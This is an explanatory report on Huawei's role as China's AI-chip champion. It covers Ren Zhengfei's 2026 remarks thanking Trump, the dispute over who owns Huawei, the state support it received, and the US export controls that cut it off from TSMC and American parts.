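# Huawei as China's national AI champion, and Ren Zhengfei's remarks of November 2026

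## What Ren Zhengfei said in November 2026

Huawei is a Chinese technology company based in Shenzhen that sells telephone-network equipment, smartphones and chips. Since 2019 the United States has tried to cut it off from American technology. Huawei's Ascend processors, used to train and run artificial intelligence models, are the main Chinese alternative to chips from Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, is 82 and still its chief executive. Keith Bradsher and Adam Satariano of The New York Times interviewed him at the company's headquarters in October 2026, and the newspaper published their report on 26 November.

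This account of Ren's remarks is secondhand. It draws on *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026), which summarised the Times report a day later for The Next Web, a technology news site. The Times report appeared two days after a New York jury convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets and of bank fraud, and ten days after Washington moved to tighten its chip rules again. Ren gave the interview in October, before both events, so he was not responding to them.

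### The remarks

Ren told the Times that Huawei became "a company of our own country" after the American crackdown. This implies that it had been something else before, presumably an international business that bought American parts and sold wherever it could. The English phrase is ambiguous. Ren may have meant that Huawei now depends on Chinese suppliers and customers, that it works towards the state's aims, or only that the Chinese public has come to regard it as theirs. The phrase alone does not establish who owns the shares.

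In *Ο ιδρυτής της Huawei ευχαριστεί ειρωνικά τον Trump*, an account of the interview for a Greek technology site, Amprazis (2026) focused on suppliers, reporting that the sanctions forced Huawei to build a complete supply chain inside China and that it can now survive without any American technology. Surviving is easier than keeping up, though, and China still lacks the most advanced chipmaking equipment, as Stan points out.

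Ren also thanked Donald Trump. "Pass on our thanks to him," he told the reporters, and asked them to tell the story of the Trump Corridor as well. Huawei executives use that name for a gilded hallway at the headquarters, after the president whose first-term campaign tried to shut the company out of advanced chips and foreign telecoms networks. Amprazis calls the thanks ironic, and the corridor's name is hard to read as anything but a joke. The joke still rests on a serious claim, that the sanctions made Huawei develop for itself what it used to buy.

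Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's chairmen, had made the same claim in June 2026, when he thanked the US government for enabling China's chip industry to grow, according to Udinmwen's TechRadar report, *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence* (2026). Xu was looking back on years of export controls, which began on 16 May 2019, when the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List of organisations that may receive US technology only under licence. *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China’s massive semiconductor supply chain* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), a summary of Xu's remarks, adds that Huawei's engineers developed hundreds of chips under those constraints. By November, the thanks had become something of a company line. They are evidence of what Huawei wants Americans to believe, but the claim itself needs other evidence, because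 a company under sanctions has an obvious interest in persuading Washington that they have backfired.

Ren sounded less cheerful in October 2024, when he told the winners of a student programming contest, "Even now, we can't say we've secured survival," according to Fortune (2024). He complained that 99% of Chinese companies could still work with the United States and had more computing power than Huawei did. Two years before he thanked Trump, Ren was describing the sanctions as a handicap that Huawei's Chinese rivals did not share.

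By June 2025 the tone had changed. Caixin Global's *Huawei Founder Says U.S. Chip Ban Won’t Hold China Back* (2025) reported an interview in which Ren played down the export restrictions and pointed to China's power supply, its telecoms networks and how quickly its factories were adopting AI. Lim (2025), in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*, picked out two more technical reasons for the same confidence, open-source design and new ways of packaging chips together. Yet Ren also conceded that Huawei's chips "still lag behind the US by a generation", which an investor newsletter, ARPU's *How US Chip Sanctions Are Building a Fortress for Huawei*, found hard to reconcile with the advice not to worry.

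Ren's boldest remark of 2026 is his prediction that China will eventually overtake the United States in chips. Stan paraphrases it and does not quote him. The prediction has no date, so it can never be proved wrong. It also does not specify what overtaking would mean. China could make more chips than the United States while its best chip remained worse than Nvidia's best.

Huawei does have an argument for it, which others at the company have made at more length. In August 2026 its chief semiconductor scientist warned that Western chip companies, including Nvidia, were approaching physical limits they could not get past. Zhang (2026), in *Western chip giants could hit their limits*, reported the warning and Huawei's alternative path for China Daily, a state newspaper. A month earlier Ren had backed a framework that Huawei calls the Tau Scaling Law. Cao (2026), in *Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law*,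 reported that Ren considered it crucial to survival because it would let Huawei improve its chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuit patterns and whose machines China cannot buy. If the leading companies are about to reach their limits, a follower that has found another way to improve its chips can pass them. But this requires the limits to be close and the alternative to work, and Huawei is so far the main source for both claims.

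### What the newspaper added

Several statements in coverage of the interview came from the Times, not Ren. The newspaper reported that Huawei spends more than US$27 billion a year on research and development, a figure that covers the whole company and not just AI. It also described Ascend as China's leading alternative to Nvidia's chips. Stan attributes both statements to the newspaper, but Amprazis combines the spending figure with Ren's remarks, which makes it seem that Ren explained how US$27 billion a year freed Huawei from American suppliers.

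The account also describes Huawei's work with Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, whose models are used around the world, to adapt their models to Ascend chips. Huawei responds to the objection that its chips are weak by saying that a system linking enough of them can rival Nvidia's. Caixin Global (2025) described an early example, a cluster of 384 Ascend chips that can deliver nearly double the throughput of Nvidia's competing system but uses more energy. Stan contrasts this with an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

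Stan does not quote Ren using the term "national champion". In the study of industrial policy, the term means a company that a government favours and relies on to lead an industry it considers strategic, whoever owns the company. Journalists describe Huawei in similar terms. *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (Irish Times, 2026) describes it as "spearheading Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency" in critical technologies, and *AI半導体量産に走る「ファーウェイ」*, in the Japanese business magazine FACTA (2026), gives it the central role in China's effort to make its own semiconductors.

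The two parts of the definition need different evidence. Subsidies, orders and protection from competitors would show that Beijing favours Huawei. Evidence that Beijing's AI plans would suffer badly if Huawei failed would show that Beijing relies on it. A private company can meet both conditions, even though many state-owned companies meet neither.

### What Huawei sells

Huawei was already a large business when it added AI. It has the biggest share of the world market in telecoms equipment, FACTA reports. It also makes phones and tablets, writes their operating system, HarmonyOS, and supplies Chinese electric-car makers with in-car software and automated driving systems. Fortune put its 2023 sales at almost US$100 billion. Income from these other businesses can pay for many years of chip development before the chips earn much.

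In AI, Huawei mainly wants to sell the hardware that runs other companies' models. Guo Ping, who chairs its supervisory board, explained this to newly hired graduates in a talk that Huawei made public in September 2026. According to a summary translated in *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026), Guo told them that the goal in computing is to become Nvidia. He saw Huawei's core advantage in helping customers build good models and making sure that any large model in the world would run efficiently on its hardware, rather than in models of its own. *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026) described the ambition in two steps, to replace Nvidia in China and to compete with it elsewhere.

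### Chips, memory and factories

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To produce the next word of an answer, a computer turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters, adds up the products, and repeats the same arithmetic on the results through many more layers. Each step is simple, but there are an enormous number of them, and most can run at the same time because they do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores suited to varied work, while an AI chip has thousands of small units that do this one kind of arithmetic in parallel.

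Training sets the parameters. The computer runs text through the model, compares the predicted next word with the real one, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly. It repeats this over trillions of words. Training takes thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results, so a slow network or a failed chip can hold up the whole job.

Inference is running the finished model to answer users. The parameters stay fixed and a single answer needs far less computing than training, though a popular service produces a great many answers. A chipmaker that is behind will usually find inference the easier market to enter, because a customer can spread the requests over many small groups of weaker chips. Training a large model is harder, but Ascend chips have now done it at some scale. 정 (2026) reported in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*, citing the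 Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that China Telecom took a model with 285 billion parameters from initial training to inference on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips.

That model's size also helps to explain why memory matters. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, its 285 billion parameters fill 570 gigabytes, several times what one such chip can hold. The operator has to divide the model among chips, and each chip has to fetch its share of the parameters from memory before it can multiply anything. A chip that can hold a smaller model of 100 gigabytes, and whose memory delivers 2,000 gigabytes a second, can read the whole model at most 20 times a second. If every word requires a full read, one user gets at most 20 words a second, however fast the arithmetic units are. One read can serve many users, and some models use only part of their parameters for each word, but memory speed still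 limits output.

An AI chip with a good processor and poor memory spends much of its time waiting for data. The industry's remedy is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. They place the stack right beside the processor, with thousands of connections between the two. HBM is hard to make, and South Korean and American companies dominate the supply, so Huawei faces a shortage of memory as well as processors. Liu and Thurm reported in *Huawei Leads Chinese Effort to Compete With Nvidia’s AI Chips* that Huawei leads a government-backed group of Chinese semiconductor companies seeking memory breakthroughs.

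How good a processor can be depends heavily on its process node, the generation of chipmaking technology used to make it. The industry names nodes in nanometres. The figures long ago stopped matching any measurement on the chip, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and usually less electricity per calculation. A designer stuck on an older node can make the chip bigger, join two chips in one package or link more packages together, but all of these add expense and use more power. The node mentioned most often for Huawei is 7 nanometres. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025), drawing on the Financial Times, described a production line in Shenzhen for 7-nanometre phone and Ascend processors, apparently Huawei's first attempt to manufacture high-end chips itself. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, was already made on a more advanced node.

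Most companies that design chips have them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the largest and most advanced foundry, and it makes Nvidia's AI processors. SMIC is its main counterpart in mainland China and works without EUV machines. US rules keep TSMC from manufacturing for Huawei, so Huawei has to rely on SMIC and any plants it can get running itself.

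Nvidia also has an advantage in software. Programmers use its chips through software called CUDA, and the world's main AI companies have built their models on it, so a Chinese laboratory that switches to other chips has to adapt its software. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. According to Zhou, Guo suggested in the same talk that AI technology is changing fast enough to weaken the protection CUDA gives Nvidia.

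### What the remarks leave open

The phrase "a company of our own country" could refer to who owns Huawei's shares, to its suppliers, or to what Beijing asks of it and gives it in return. Huawei's critics and executives have argued about the shares for far longer than they have argued about AI.

Ren's confidence in Huawei's AI business is compatible with Epoch AI's 4% figure if he is talking about the distant future, or if Huawei can sell every chip it makes to Chinese customers who cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips. The two are much harder to reconcile if he means that Huawei can already replace Nvidia.

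Ren and Xu say the sanctions made Huawei what it is. But Taipei Times (2025) noted that Beijing wanted Chinese companies to run on Chinese chips before Washington imposed any curbs, though it judged that outside pressure had "undoubtedly forced China to double down". Anyone who credits Trump with Huawei's rise therefore has to separate what the sanctions caused from what Beijing would have paid for anyway, and also consider what Huawei lost.

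## 1987 to 2019: a private company whose ownership was disputed

Ren went into business in his forties and came from outside the Chinese establishment. His parents were schoolteachers in rural Guizhou. During the Cultural Revolution, the upheaval that Mao Zedong launched in 1966, his father was sent to a labour camp, partly because he had once worked for the Nationalists, the Communists' old enemies. Ren later complained that he missed promotions however hard he worked. Eva Dou, a Washington Post reporter, gives this account in ChinaTalk's *The House of Huawei*, an interview about her 2025 history of the company, *House of Huawei*.

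According to *Why is Huawei So Strange?*, Colin Hawes's study of the company's structure and its dealings with the state, Ren served in the army's engineering corps from 1974 to 1983 and helped build a chemical-fibre plant that China had bought from a French company. He lost the job when the army shrank. Foreign critics have made much of his time in the army, though the work Hawes describes was fairly routine. Ren told reporters that he never held a military rank, according to Fortune (2019), though he belongs to the Communist Party.

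Ren Zhengfei and five other investors founded Huawei in Shenzhen in 1987 with 21,000 yuan, then about US$3,000. It bought telephone switches, which connect callers to one another, from a Hong Kong supplier and resold them to hotels and other businesses. Private companies were still new in China, and Huawei had trouble getting customers to pay. So Ren paid a state enterprise to register Huawei as one of its "collective" subsidiaries, which made it look official. People in China called this common disguise a "red cap", and Huawei kept it until 1997.

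By the early 1990s Huawei was designing its own switches. *Huawei the Hydra* (2025), Phenomenal World's review of Dou's book, recounts that Beijing wanted Chinese suppliers for its telephone network but favored Great Dragon, a state-owned company, over Huawei. Software faults in Great Dragon's switches largely eliminated it as a competitor.

Huawei found an unusual way to sell to the state. From 1993 it set up joint ventures with provincial and local telecoms offices, reaching 27 ventures by the end of the decade, and let those offices' officials and employees buy shares. The people who chose which switches to buy therefore earned a share of the profit on them, and their returns reached 70% in some years. Hawes notes that no rule explicitly forbade this. The state-owned partners could also borrow from state banks at rates most private companies could not get, and they spent the money on Huawei's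 equipment. Huawei's revenue rose from about 100 million yuan in 1992 to 25.5 billion in 2001. By then the government had banned such side businesses and required competitive tenders, and Huawei was buying out its partners.

Abroad, Huawei first sold to poorer countries that could not afford Western equipment. A British contract in 2005 led to wider sales in Europe, and by 2015 Huawei supplied half of the continent's 4G equipment, Phenomenal World reports. Lower labour costs helped it grow, as did heavy research spending, which Fortune (2018) put at US$57 billion over ten years. Competitors alleged that it also benefited from copying. Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, sued Huawei over software that Cisco said contained the same bugs as its own. By the late 2010s Huawei was the largest telecoms-equipment maker in the world, and American officials were asking who owned it.

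### Who holds the shares

Huawei Investment & Holding, a holding company, owns all of Huawei Technologies, which makes and sells the equipment. The holding company has two registered shareholders, Ren and a trade union committee. Ren held about 1.14% at the time of the 2018 annual report and the committee held the other 98.86%, according to *Who Owns Huawei?* (Balding and Clarke, 2019), the paper that made the structure famous.

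Employees are not listed on that register. Those who take part in the scheme, more than 90,000 in 2019, hold what Huawei calls virtual shares. Jiang Xisheng, the chief secretary of the board, explained the terms at a press briefing in April 2019 (transcript in Huawei, 2019). Employees buy the shares with their own money, at a price based on the company's net assets. They receive part of any profit Huawei distributes, and they lose money if the shares fall in value. They can sell only to Huawei, and can ask it to buy some back each year. When they leave, Huawei buys back the rest, unless they are at least 45 and have worked there for eight years.

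Holders of virtual shares also elect a Representatives' Commission of 115 people for a five-year term, with one vote per share. The commission picks the board of directors, which had 17 members in 2018, and a supervisory board of ten. The two registered shareholders then formally approve the choice. Ren can veto nominations to both boards, increases in capital, changes to the capital structure and amendments to the main governance rules. Jiang stressed that Ren cannot decide these matters alone.

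The voting favours people who are already senior. Longer-serving managers tend to hold more shares and so have more votes. Hawes also found that 32 of the 115 seats are "default" positions, which he takes to mean that senior managers fill them automatically. However, if Huawei has applied a 2013 rule as planned, employees with 15% of the votes can veto important decisions themselves.

Jiang said Huawei used a trade union because the law limits the number of shareholders. The Chinese law scholar Wang Jun explained this more fully in a paper that appears in English as Pekingnology's *Who Really Owns Huawei?*. A limited liability company in China may have at most 50 shareholders. A joint-stock company may have more, but above 200 it comes under the securities regulator, which would have to approve new issues of shares to staff. A union counts as one shareholder, however many employees hold shares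 through it. Shenzhen's 1997 rules required companies with employee shares to use a union in this way, and Huawei reorganised accordingly that year.

### Do the employees own it?

Christopher Balding, an economist, and Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law, published their paper in April 2019. In December 2018, Canada had detained Ren's daughter Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, on an American fraud charge. The United States added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019.

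Balding and Clarke argue that employees own only a contract, not part of the company. Staff once held real stock, but in 2001 they exchanged it for virtual shares. A virtual share gives its holder a contractual claim against the company, which could break the contract if it paid damages. They conclude that the shares are a profit-sharing scheme, and they describe the ten-volume shareholder register, which Huawei shows to journalists under glass, as "Potemkin".

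Jiang replied that people in a profit-sharing scheme do not put in their own money, bear losses or elect representatives. He also said that if Huawei closed down, its remaining assets would go to the employees in proportion to their shares. Wang agrees and calls virtual shares an "extraordinary common stock". He points out that foreign investors in many Chinese internet companies also hold only contracts and have invested a lot of money on that basis.

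The best evidence on Huawei's side is the money employees paid in. Hawes cites an estimate of 30 billion yuan, about US$4.25 billion, between 2004 and 2016, and staff do not usually pay billions into a bonus scheme. Balding and Clarke have a stronger case on what would happen if Huawei were wound up. Company law gives ordinary shareholders a claim to whatever is left after a company pays its debts, while a Huawei employee's claim rests on internal rules and on Jiang's assurance. Employees therefore have a real financial stake, but it is much weaker than what most people would call ownership.

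### Does the union make it state-owned?

Balding and Clarke's more serious claim is that if a union of the usual Chinese kind really owns almost 99% of Huawei, then the company "may be deemed effectively state-owned". Chinese unions belong to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party controls and whose head sits on the Politburo. Union officials answer to the union at the level above. When a union dissolves, its remaining assets go to that higher union, and its members get nothing.

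That sentence depends on the committee's ownership being genuine and on the committee working the way Chinese unions normally do. Balding and Clarke did not claim to have shown either. They said Huawei had the documents and could settle the matter.

Huawei answered that its union does two unrelated jobs. As a union, it is registered with Shenzhen's union federation, pays dues and runs basketball and badminton clubs. As a shareholder, it holds the employees' shares in name only, and the Representatives' Commission makes the decisions. Jiang said that there was no relationship between the commission and the union committee. He then told reporters that six of the committee's seven members were also on the commission, and that three sat on the supervisory board. This overlap weakens Huawei's claim of separation, but it does little to support the theory of state ownership, because it suggests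 that the committee was full of Huawei managers. Jiang said that Huawei's own departments had recommended the members.

Hawes and Wang have better evidence than Jiang did. According to Hawes, the 1997 Shenzhen rules stated that a union registered as a shareholder held the shares on behalf of employees and had no power to decide anything itself. Wang cites the national federation's own accounts, which put the assets of all union enterprises and institutions above county level at about 52 billion yuan in 2017. Huawei alone had assets of 505 billion yuan, almost ten times that total, which suggests that the federation did not think it owned Huawei.

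Wang's translator discloses that he works for Xinhua, the state news agency, and says he translated the paper on his own initiative. The accounting point doesn't depend on trusting him, but it can't establish how the Party would behave in a crisis. Wang himself says interference by a higher union would be improper and very unlikely, which leaves it possible. Still, "state-owned" looks wrong as a description of the ordinary legal position.

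### Who controls it?

The two sides disagree less about who controls Huawei than about who owns it. Wang, who defends Huawei's claim to be employee-owned, thinks it more realistic to say that management controls the company than that the union does. Hawes says that senior managers, and Ren above all, have the most influence. Balding and Clarke end by asking who governs Huawei "other than Ren Zhengfei". According to The Strategist's *Bookshelf* (2025), a review from an Australian policy institute, Dou concludes that the formal structure matters little and that Ren and a group of top executives make the key decisions.

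Founders outside China also control companies in which they own only a small share. Hawes mentions Google, whose founders had 51.3% of the votes with 14% of the equity. But Google is publicly traded, so it has to disclose far more about itself than Huawei does. Zhong (2019) observed in *Who Owns Huawei?*, a New York Times report on Jiang's briefing, that without the scrutiny public companies face, outsiders can only decide whether to believe Huawei.

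### Working with the state without belonging to it

The Chinese state has many ways to influence a company it does not own. The Party has had a branch inside Huawei since 1995. By 2007 it had 12,000 members, around 14% of the workforce, and its secretary later sat on the supervisory board. Hawes thinks the branch mostly looks after ethics and morale, but he bases this largely on what its own officials have said. He also finds no movement of senior people between government and Huawei. But in China Books Review's *Eva Dou on Huawei and Chinese Tech* (2025), the interviewer raised critics' point that Huawei's own website had linked its long-serving chairwoman to the Ministry of State Security.

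The claim that Huawei had military backing is repeated more widely than the evidence warrants. Hawes traces it to a magazine article from 2000. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, relied on that article in 2005, and a congressional committee relied on RAND in 2012. Huawei told the committee that the army accounted for 0.1% of its sales.

Dou explains why Ren would follow Beijing without being ordered to. She told ChinaTalk about Stone Group, the most promising Chinese technology company of the 1980s. Its founder, whom entrepreneurs of Ren's generation had revered, supported the Tiananmen protests in 1989, had to flee the country and never returned. The company never fulfilled its promise. Ren told his staff that patriotism was a job requirement. But he was wary of borrowing from state banks because he thought a company that came to resemble a state enterprise would fail.

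Dou portrays Ren as neither an agent of the state nor independent of it. In Dou's account, he anticipated where policy was going and acted early, and Huawei expanded overseas when Beijing wanted companies to do so. Hawes makes a similar case from the company's interests, which often matched the government's but sometimes did not. For instance, hidden access for Chinese spies would ruin Huawei's foreign sales if anyone found it. But he accepts that Huawei could not refuse a direct order to help the security services. For a foreign government deciding whether to let Huawei build its phone network, this probably matters more than who is listed as owning the company's shares.

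### What Beijing gave before 2019

*State Support Helped Fuel Huawei's Global Rise* (Yap, 2019), a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the largest estimate of state help, as much as US$75 billion. That total combines very different kinds of support.

| Form of support | Yap's estimate | Huawei's position |
|---|---|---|
| Credit lines for Huawei's customers from two state policy banks | More than US$30 billion over two decades | Customers seldom used more than 10% of the main line |
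| Loans, export credits and other finance for Huawei or its customers | US$16 billion since 1998 | Most of its lenders are not Chinese, and it pays commercial rates |
| Tax savings | Up to US$25 billion, 2008 to 2018 | Other technology companies could get them too |
| Cheap land in Dongguan | About US$2 billion, 2014 to 2018 | Declined to comment |
| Grants | US$1.6 billion since 2008 | "Small and non-material" |

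About three-fifths of the US$75 billion is credit. Borrowers never drew some of it, and they have to repay what they did draw. The subsidy in a loan is the interest that the borrower saves. Yap found that the policy banks lent to Huawei's customers in developing countries at about 3%, around half of China's benchmark rate. Huawei's deputy chairman said in 2011 that one of those banks, China Development Bank, had lent customers US$10 billion since 2004. Even if customers had owed all of it at once, a discount of three percentage points would have saved them roughly US$300 million a year, far less than US$30 billion.

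Cheap credit can still decide who wins a contract. In 2009 Huawei offered Pakistan a surveillance system for Islamabad that the government could not afford. The Export-Import Bank of China agreed to lend US$124.7 million over 20 years and to waive most of the interest, on condition that Pakistan chose Huawei. Pakistan dropped the competitive bidding that its own rules required, so a rival with better equipment would have had no chance to show it.

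The grants matter less than their prominence in the argument suggests. They totalled US$1.6 billion in the five years to 2018, less than 3% of the US$57 billion that Huawei spent on research over roughly the same period. They were still 17 times what Nokia reported, and Ericsson reported none. Grants grew more than fourfold between 2019 and 2023, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Despite U.S. sanctions, Huawei has come “roaring back”* (2024). Western governments also help their exporters. Yap records about US$10 billion in credit assistance from Sweden for its technology and telecoms companies.

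Huawei replied publicly that it received "some policy support" but never any "additional or special treatment", as South China Morning Post's *Huawei says relationship with Chinese government ‘no different’* reported. The denial of special treatment is hard to believe. Around 1998, anonymous accusers claimed that local tax breaks for Huawei amounted to tax evasion, and its business slumped. The mayor of Shenzhen took the problem to Wu Bangguo, the vice premier in charge of state companies. Wu hesitated because he regarded Huawei as private, but then sent in a team of auditors, and Huawei was cleared within weeks. Few private companies could have got a vice premier to do that. The mayor's own account, given at a state conference in 2012, is about the best evidence there is that Beijing both considered Huawei private and looked after it.

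State help doesn't explain Huawei's success over its Chinese rivals, because they had it too. Under what Dou calls "controlled competition", policy banks lent to Huawei early, but the government also supported dozens of similar companies. She told ChinaTalk that state-owned rivals eventually complained to a Shenzhen official about his backing for Huawei. He answered that they had received subsidies for years and should ask themselves why they could not compete.

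### What "our own country" can mean

If Ren meant that the Chinese state owns Huawei, he was contradicting what he has said for years, that employees own all of the stock. The evidence up to 2019 does not support that reading either. Ren's remark was about a change, and there is no sign in that evidence that American pressure changed who held the shares.

He could have meant that Huawei serves national aims. It does, but "became" is wrong, because Huawei was following Beijing's priorities and borrowing from Beijing's banks long before Washington tried to stop it. Ren told Jiang Zemin, China's president from 1993 to 2003, that a country without its own telephone switches was like one without an army. A government both favours and relies on a national champion. Beijing already favoured Huawei, but relied on it less because it had kept several suppliers competing.

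"Became" is best read as referring to Huawei's suppliers and customers. Before 2019 Huawei paid IBM to teach it management, ran its phones on Google's Android and bought American chips. From 2005 onwards about half of its revenue came from abroad. The sanctions could take all of that away without any change in who owned the company.

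## 2019 to 2023: US sanctions and Huawei's research spending

In 2018 Huawei spent about US$70 billion on parts, including about US$11 billion on parts from American companies such as Qualcomm, Intel and Micron. Over the next four years the US government cut off much of the American supply, and then much of what Huawei bought in Taiwan and South Korea. It did this in stages, because each rule left a gap that Huawei could use until officials closed it.

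### The Entity List

*Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List, effective 16 May 2019. The affiliates included HiSilicon, the subsidiary that designs Huawei's chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the rule. From then on, the bureau would presume against granting a licence to send these companies any item "subject to" US export rules.

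The Bureau of Industry and Security justified listing Huawei by citing a 13-count indictment in New York, which accused the company of arranging for American goods, technology and banking services to reach Iran without a licence, and of obstructing the authorities. (Prosecutors later widened the case, which led to the conviction of November 2026.) The bureau also listed Huawei's affiliates because it expected the company to use them to get round the restrictions. It added 46 more affiliates in August 2019.

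The words "subject to" covered anything in the United States, American-made items anywhere, and foreign goods with enough controlled American content, which for China usually meant more than 25% of the value. Qualcomm's modems and Google's phone apps were therefore covered. A processor that HiSilicon designed and TSMC made in Taiwan generally was not, even though TSMC used American machines to make it. Huawei therefore lost access to many American parts, but TSMC could still make its chips.

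Within days, the bureau also softened the listing by issuing a temporary general licence that let American companies keep supporting phones and networks already in use (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019). Officials repeatedly extended the licence, finally to 13 August 2020, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items in Huawei’s Contract Manufacturing* (2020). The licence did not cover new phones, so the Mate 30, which Huawei launched in September 2019, came without Google's apps. This made little difference to buyers in China, where Google was already blocked, but it made the phone much harder to sell in Europe.

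US officials did allow some sales to Huawei. Qualcomm, for instance, got permission to supply 4G phone chips but not 5G ones. Documents that members of Congress released in 2021 recorded 113 licences, worth about US$61 billion, for sales to Huawei between November 2020 and April 2021. Actual sales may have been much lower, because a licence only permits a sale.

### Ren in 2019 and in 2026

Ren told Chinese reporters on 21 May 2019, five days after the listing, that Huawei would always need American chips. In calm times, he said, half of its chips came from American companies and half from Huawei itself. He said Huawei's own chips were cheaper, but it kept buying American ones because it did not want to grow alone. He also thanked the American companies that had helped Huawei develop.

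In 2026 he thanked Trump instead, and said the crackdown had turned Huawei into "a company of our own country", as Stan reported. The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, because in 2019 Ren was describing a choice to keep American suppliers, and in 2026 what happened after Washington removed that choice. But if his thanks are sincere, he is thanking Trump for a self-sufficiency that he had said in 2019 he would rather avoid.

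Ren had reasons to sound friendly in 2019. American suppliers were losing a large customer, and Huawei needed them to lobby for it in Washington. He also wanted to reassure his own customers. HiSilicon's president had just told staff in a letter that Huawei would start using backup chips it had developed over many years in case American supplies stopped. The letter is good evidence that Huawei started preparing for a cut-off long before Trump imposed one.

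When Ren called half the chips Huawei's own, he made the company look more independent than it was. HiSilicon designed that half, but it had no factory that could make advanced processors, so TSMC made them.

The formal ownership did not change. Huawei still describes itself as employee-owned, and puts Ren's stake at the end of 2025 at 0.59%.

### 2020: the rules reach TSMC

A year later, the United States targeted the foundry through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. The new version of the rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations*, took effect on 15 May 2020. It applied to companies with a special footnote on the Entity List, namely Huawei and its listed affiliates.

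According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the rule covered two kinds of item. The first was anything Huawei produced or developed directly from certain American technology or software, such as a chip design made with American design tools. The second was anything a foreign factory made from Huawei's technology or software, using equipment derived from certain American technology.

Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, designed phone processors with software from Cadence or Synopsys, the American companies that lead that market. TSMC then made the chips with machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and others. The finished chips might contain no American parts, so TSMC could ship them under the 2019 rule. Under the 2020 rule, TSMC needed an American licence because the design was Huawei's and the machines were American.

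TSMC is Taiwanese, but it could not realistically defy the rule because it depends on American machines and makes most of its sales to American customers. It stopped taking new orders from Huawei, which had accounted for about a seventh of TSMC's 2019 revenue. The rule allowed certain items already in production to ship until 14 September 2020, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2020).

The May rule covered only chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy a processor that another company, such as MediaTek of Taiwan, had designed for any phone maker. On 17 August 2020 the bureau dropped the design condition. Sellers then needed a licence for a chip made anywhere with the listed American technology if they knew that it would go into a Huawei product, or that Huawei was a party to the deal. The August rule also put more affiliates on the list and replaced the temporary general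 licence with a narrower one, according to a summary by Visual Compliance, which sells export-screening software. The South Korean companies that made Huawei's memory chips now needed licences too.

That August, Richard Yu, who ran the phone business, said production of Huawei's best processors would stop in September. The AI business lost its chip manufacturer at the same time, because TSMC had also been making the Ascend 910, a chip for training AI models that Huawei had launched a year earlier.

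### October 2022: rules for all of China

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department issued controls that applied to China as a whole. They covered AI chips and the machines China would need to make its own.

An AI chip needed an export licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also scored at least 4,800 for processing performance. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for training large models at the time, met both thresholds. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, and it could do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992. Nvidia then slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800, which was legal until the Commerce Department removed the link-speed threshold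 a year later.

The chipmaking rules required a licence to send American equipment to any Chinese plant that made advanced chips, which for processors meant those at the 14- or 16-nanometre node or below. They also required Americans to get a licence before helping such a plant, even if the equipment was not American. American suppliers pulled engineers out of Chinese plants within days.

These rules hurt Huawei by making it harder for SMIC, its only plausible foundry, to buy and maintain chipmaking machines. They also helped Huawei by taking Nvidia's best chips off the Chinese market, which gave Chinese companies a reason to consider Huawei's Ascend chips. The controls did not cover high-bandwidth memory until December 2024.

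### The damage

In June 2019 Ren forecast that Huawei's sales would be about US$100 billion in both 2019 and 2020, some US$30 billion below its plans. The actual results below come from Huawei's *Annual Report 2021* and *Annual Report 2024* and, for 2025, from the figures that Huawei (2026) announced in March.

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
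| 2018 | 721.2 | +19% | 59.3 |
| 2019 | 858.8 | +19% | 62.7 |
| 2020 | 891.4 | +4% | 64.6 |
| 2021 | 636.8 | −29% | 113.7 |
| 2022 | 642.3 | +1% | 35.6 |
| 2023 | 704.2 | +10% | 87.0 |
| 2024 | 862.1 | +22% | 62.6 |
| 2025 | 880.9 | +2% | 68.0 |

The damage was about as large as Ren had predicted, but it came later. Revenue grew in 2019 and 2020 despite the Entity List, then fell to US$99.9 billion in 2021, after the 2020 rules cut Huawei off from TSMC. Almost all of the decline came from the consumer business, where revenue fell from about 483 billion yuan in 2020 to 243 billion in 2021.

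Part of that fall came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. TechCentral's *Huawei revenue rises at fastest rate in five years* (2025) describes the buyer as a Shenzhen government consortium. Honor had been shipping more than 70 million phones a year, and after the sale it could again buy Qualcomm's chips and use Google's software. The deal kept Honor and its dealers in business and gave Huawei money it needed. It was also a large purchase by Huawei's home city during a crisis for the company, and no count of subsidies includes it.

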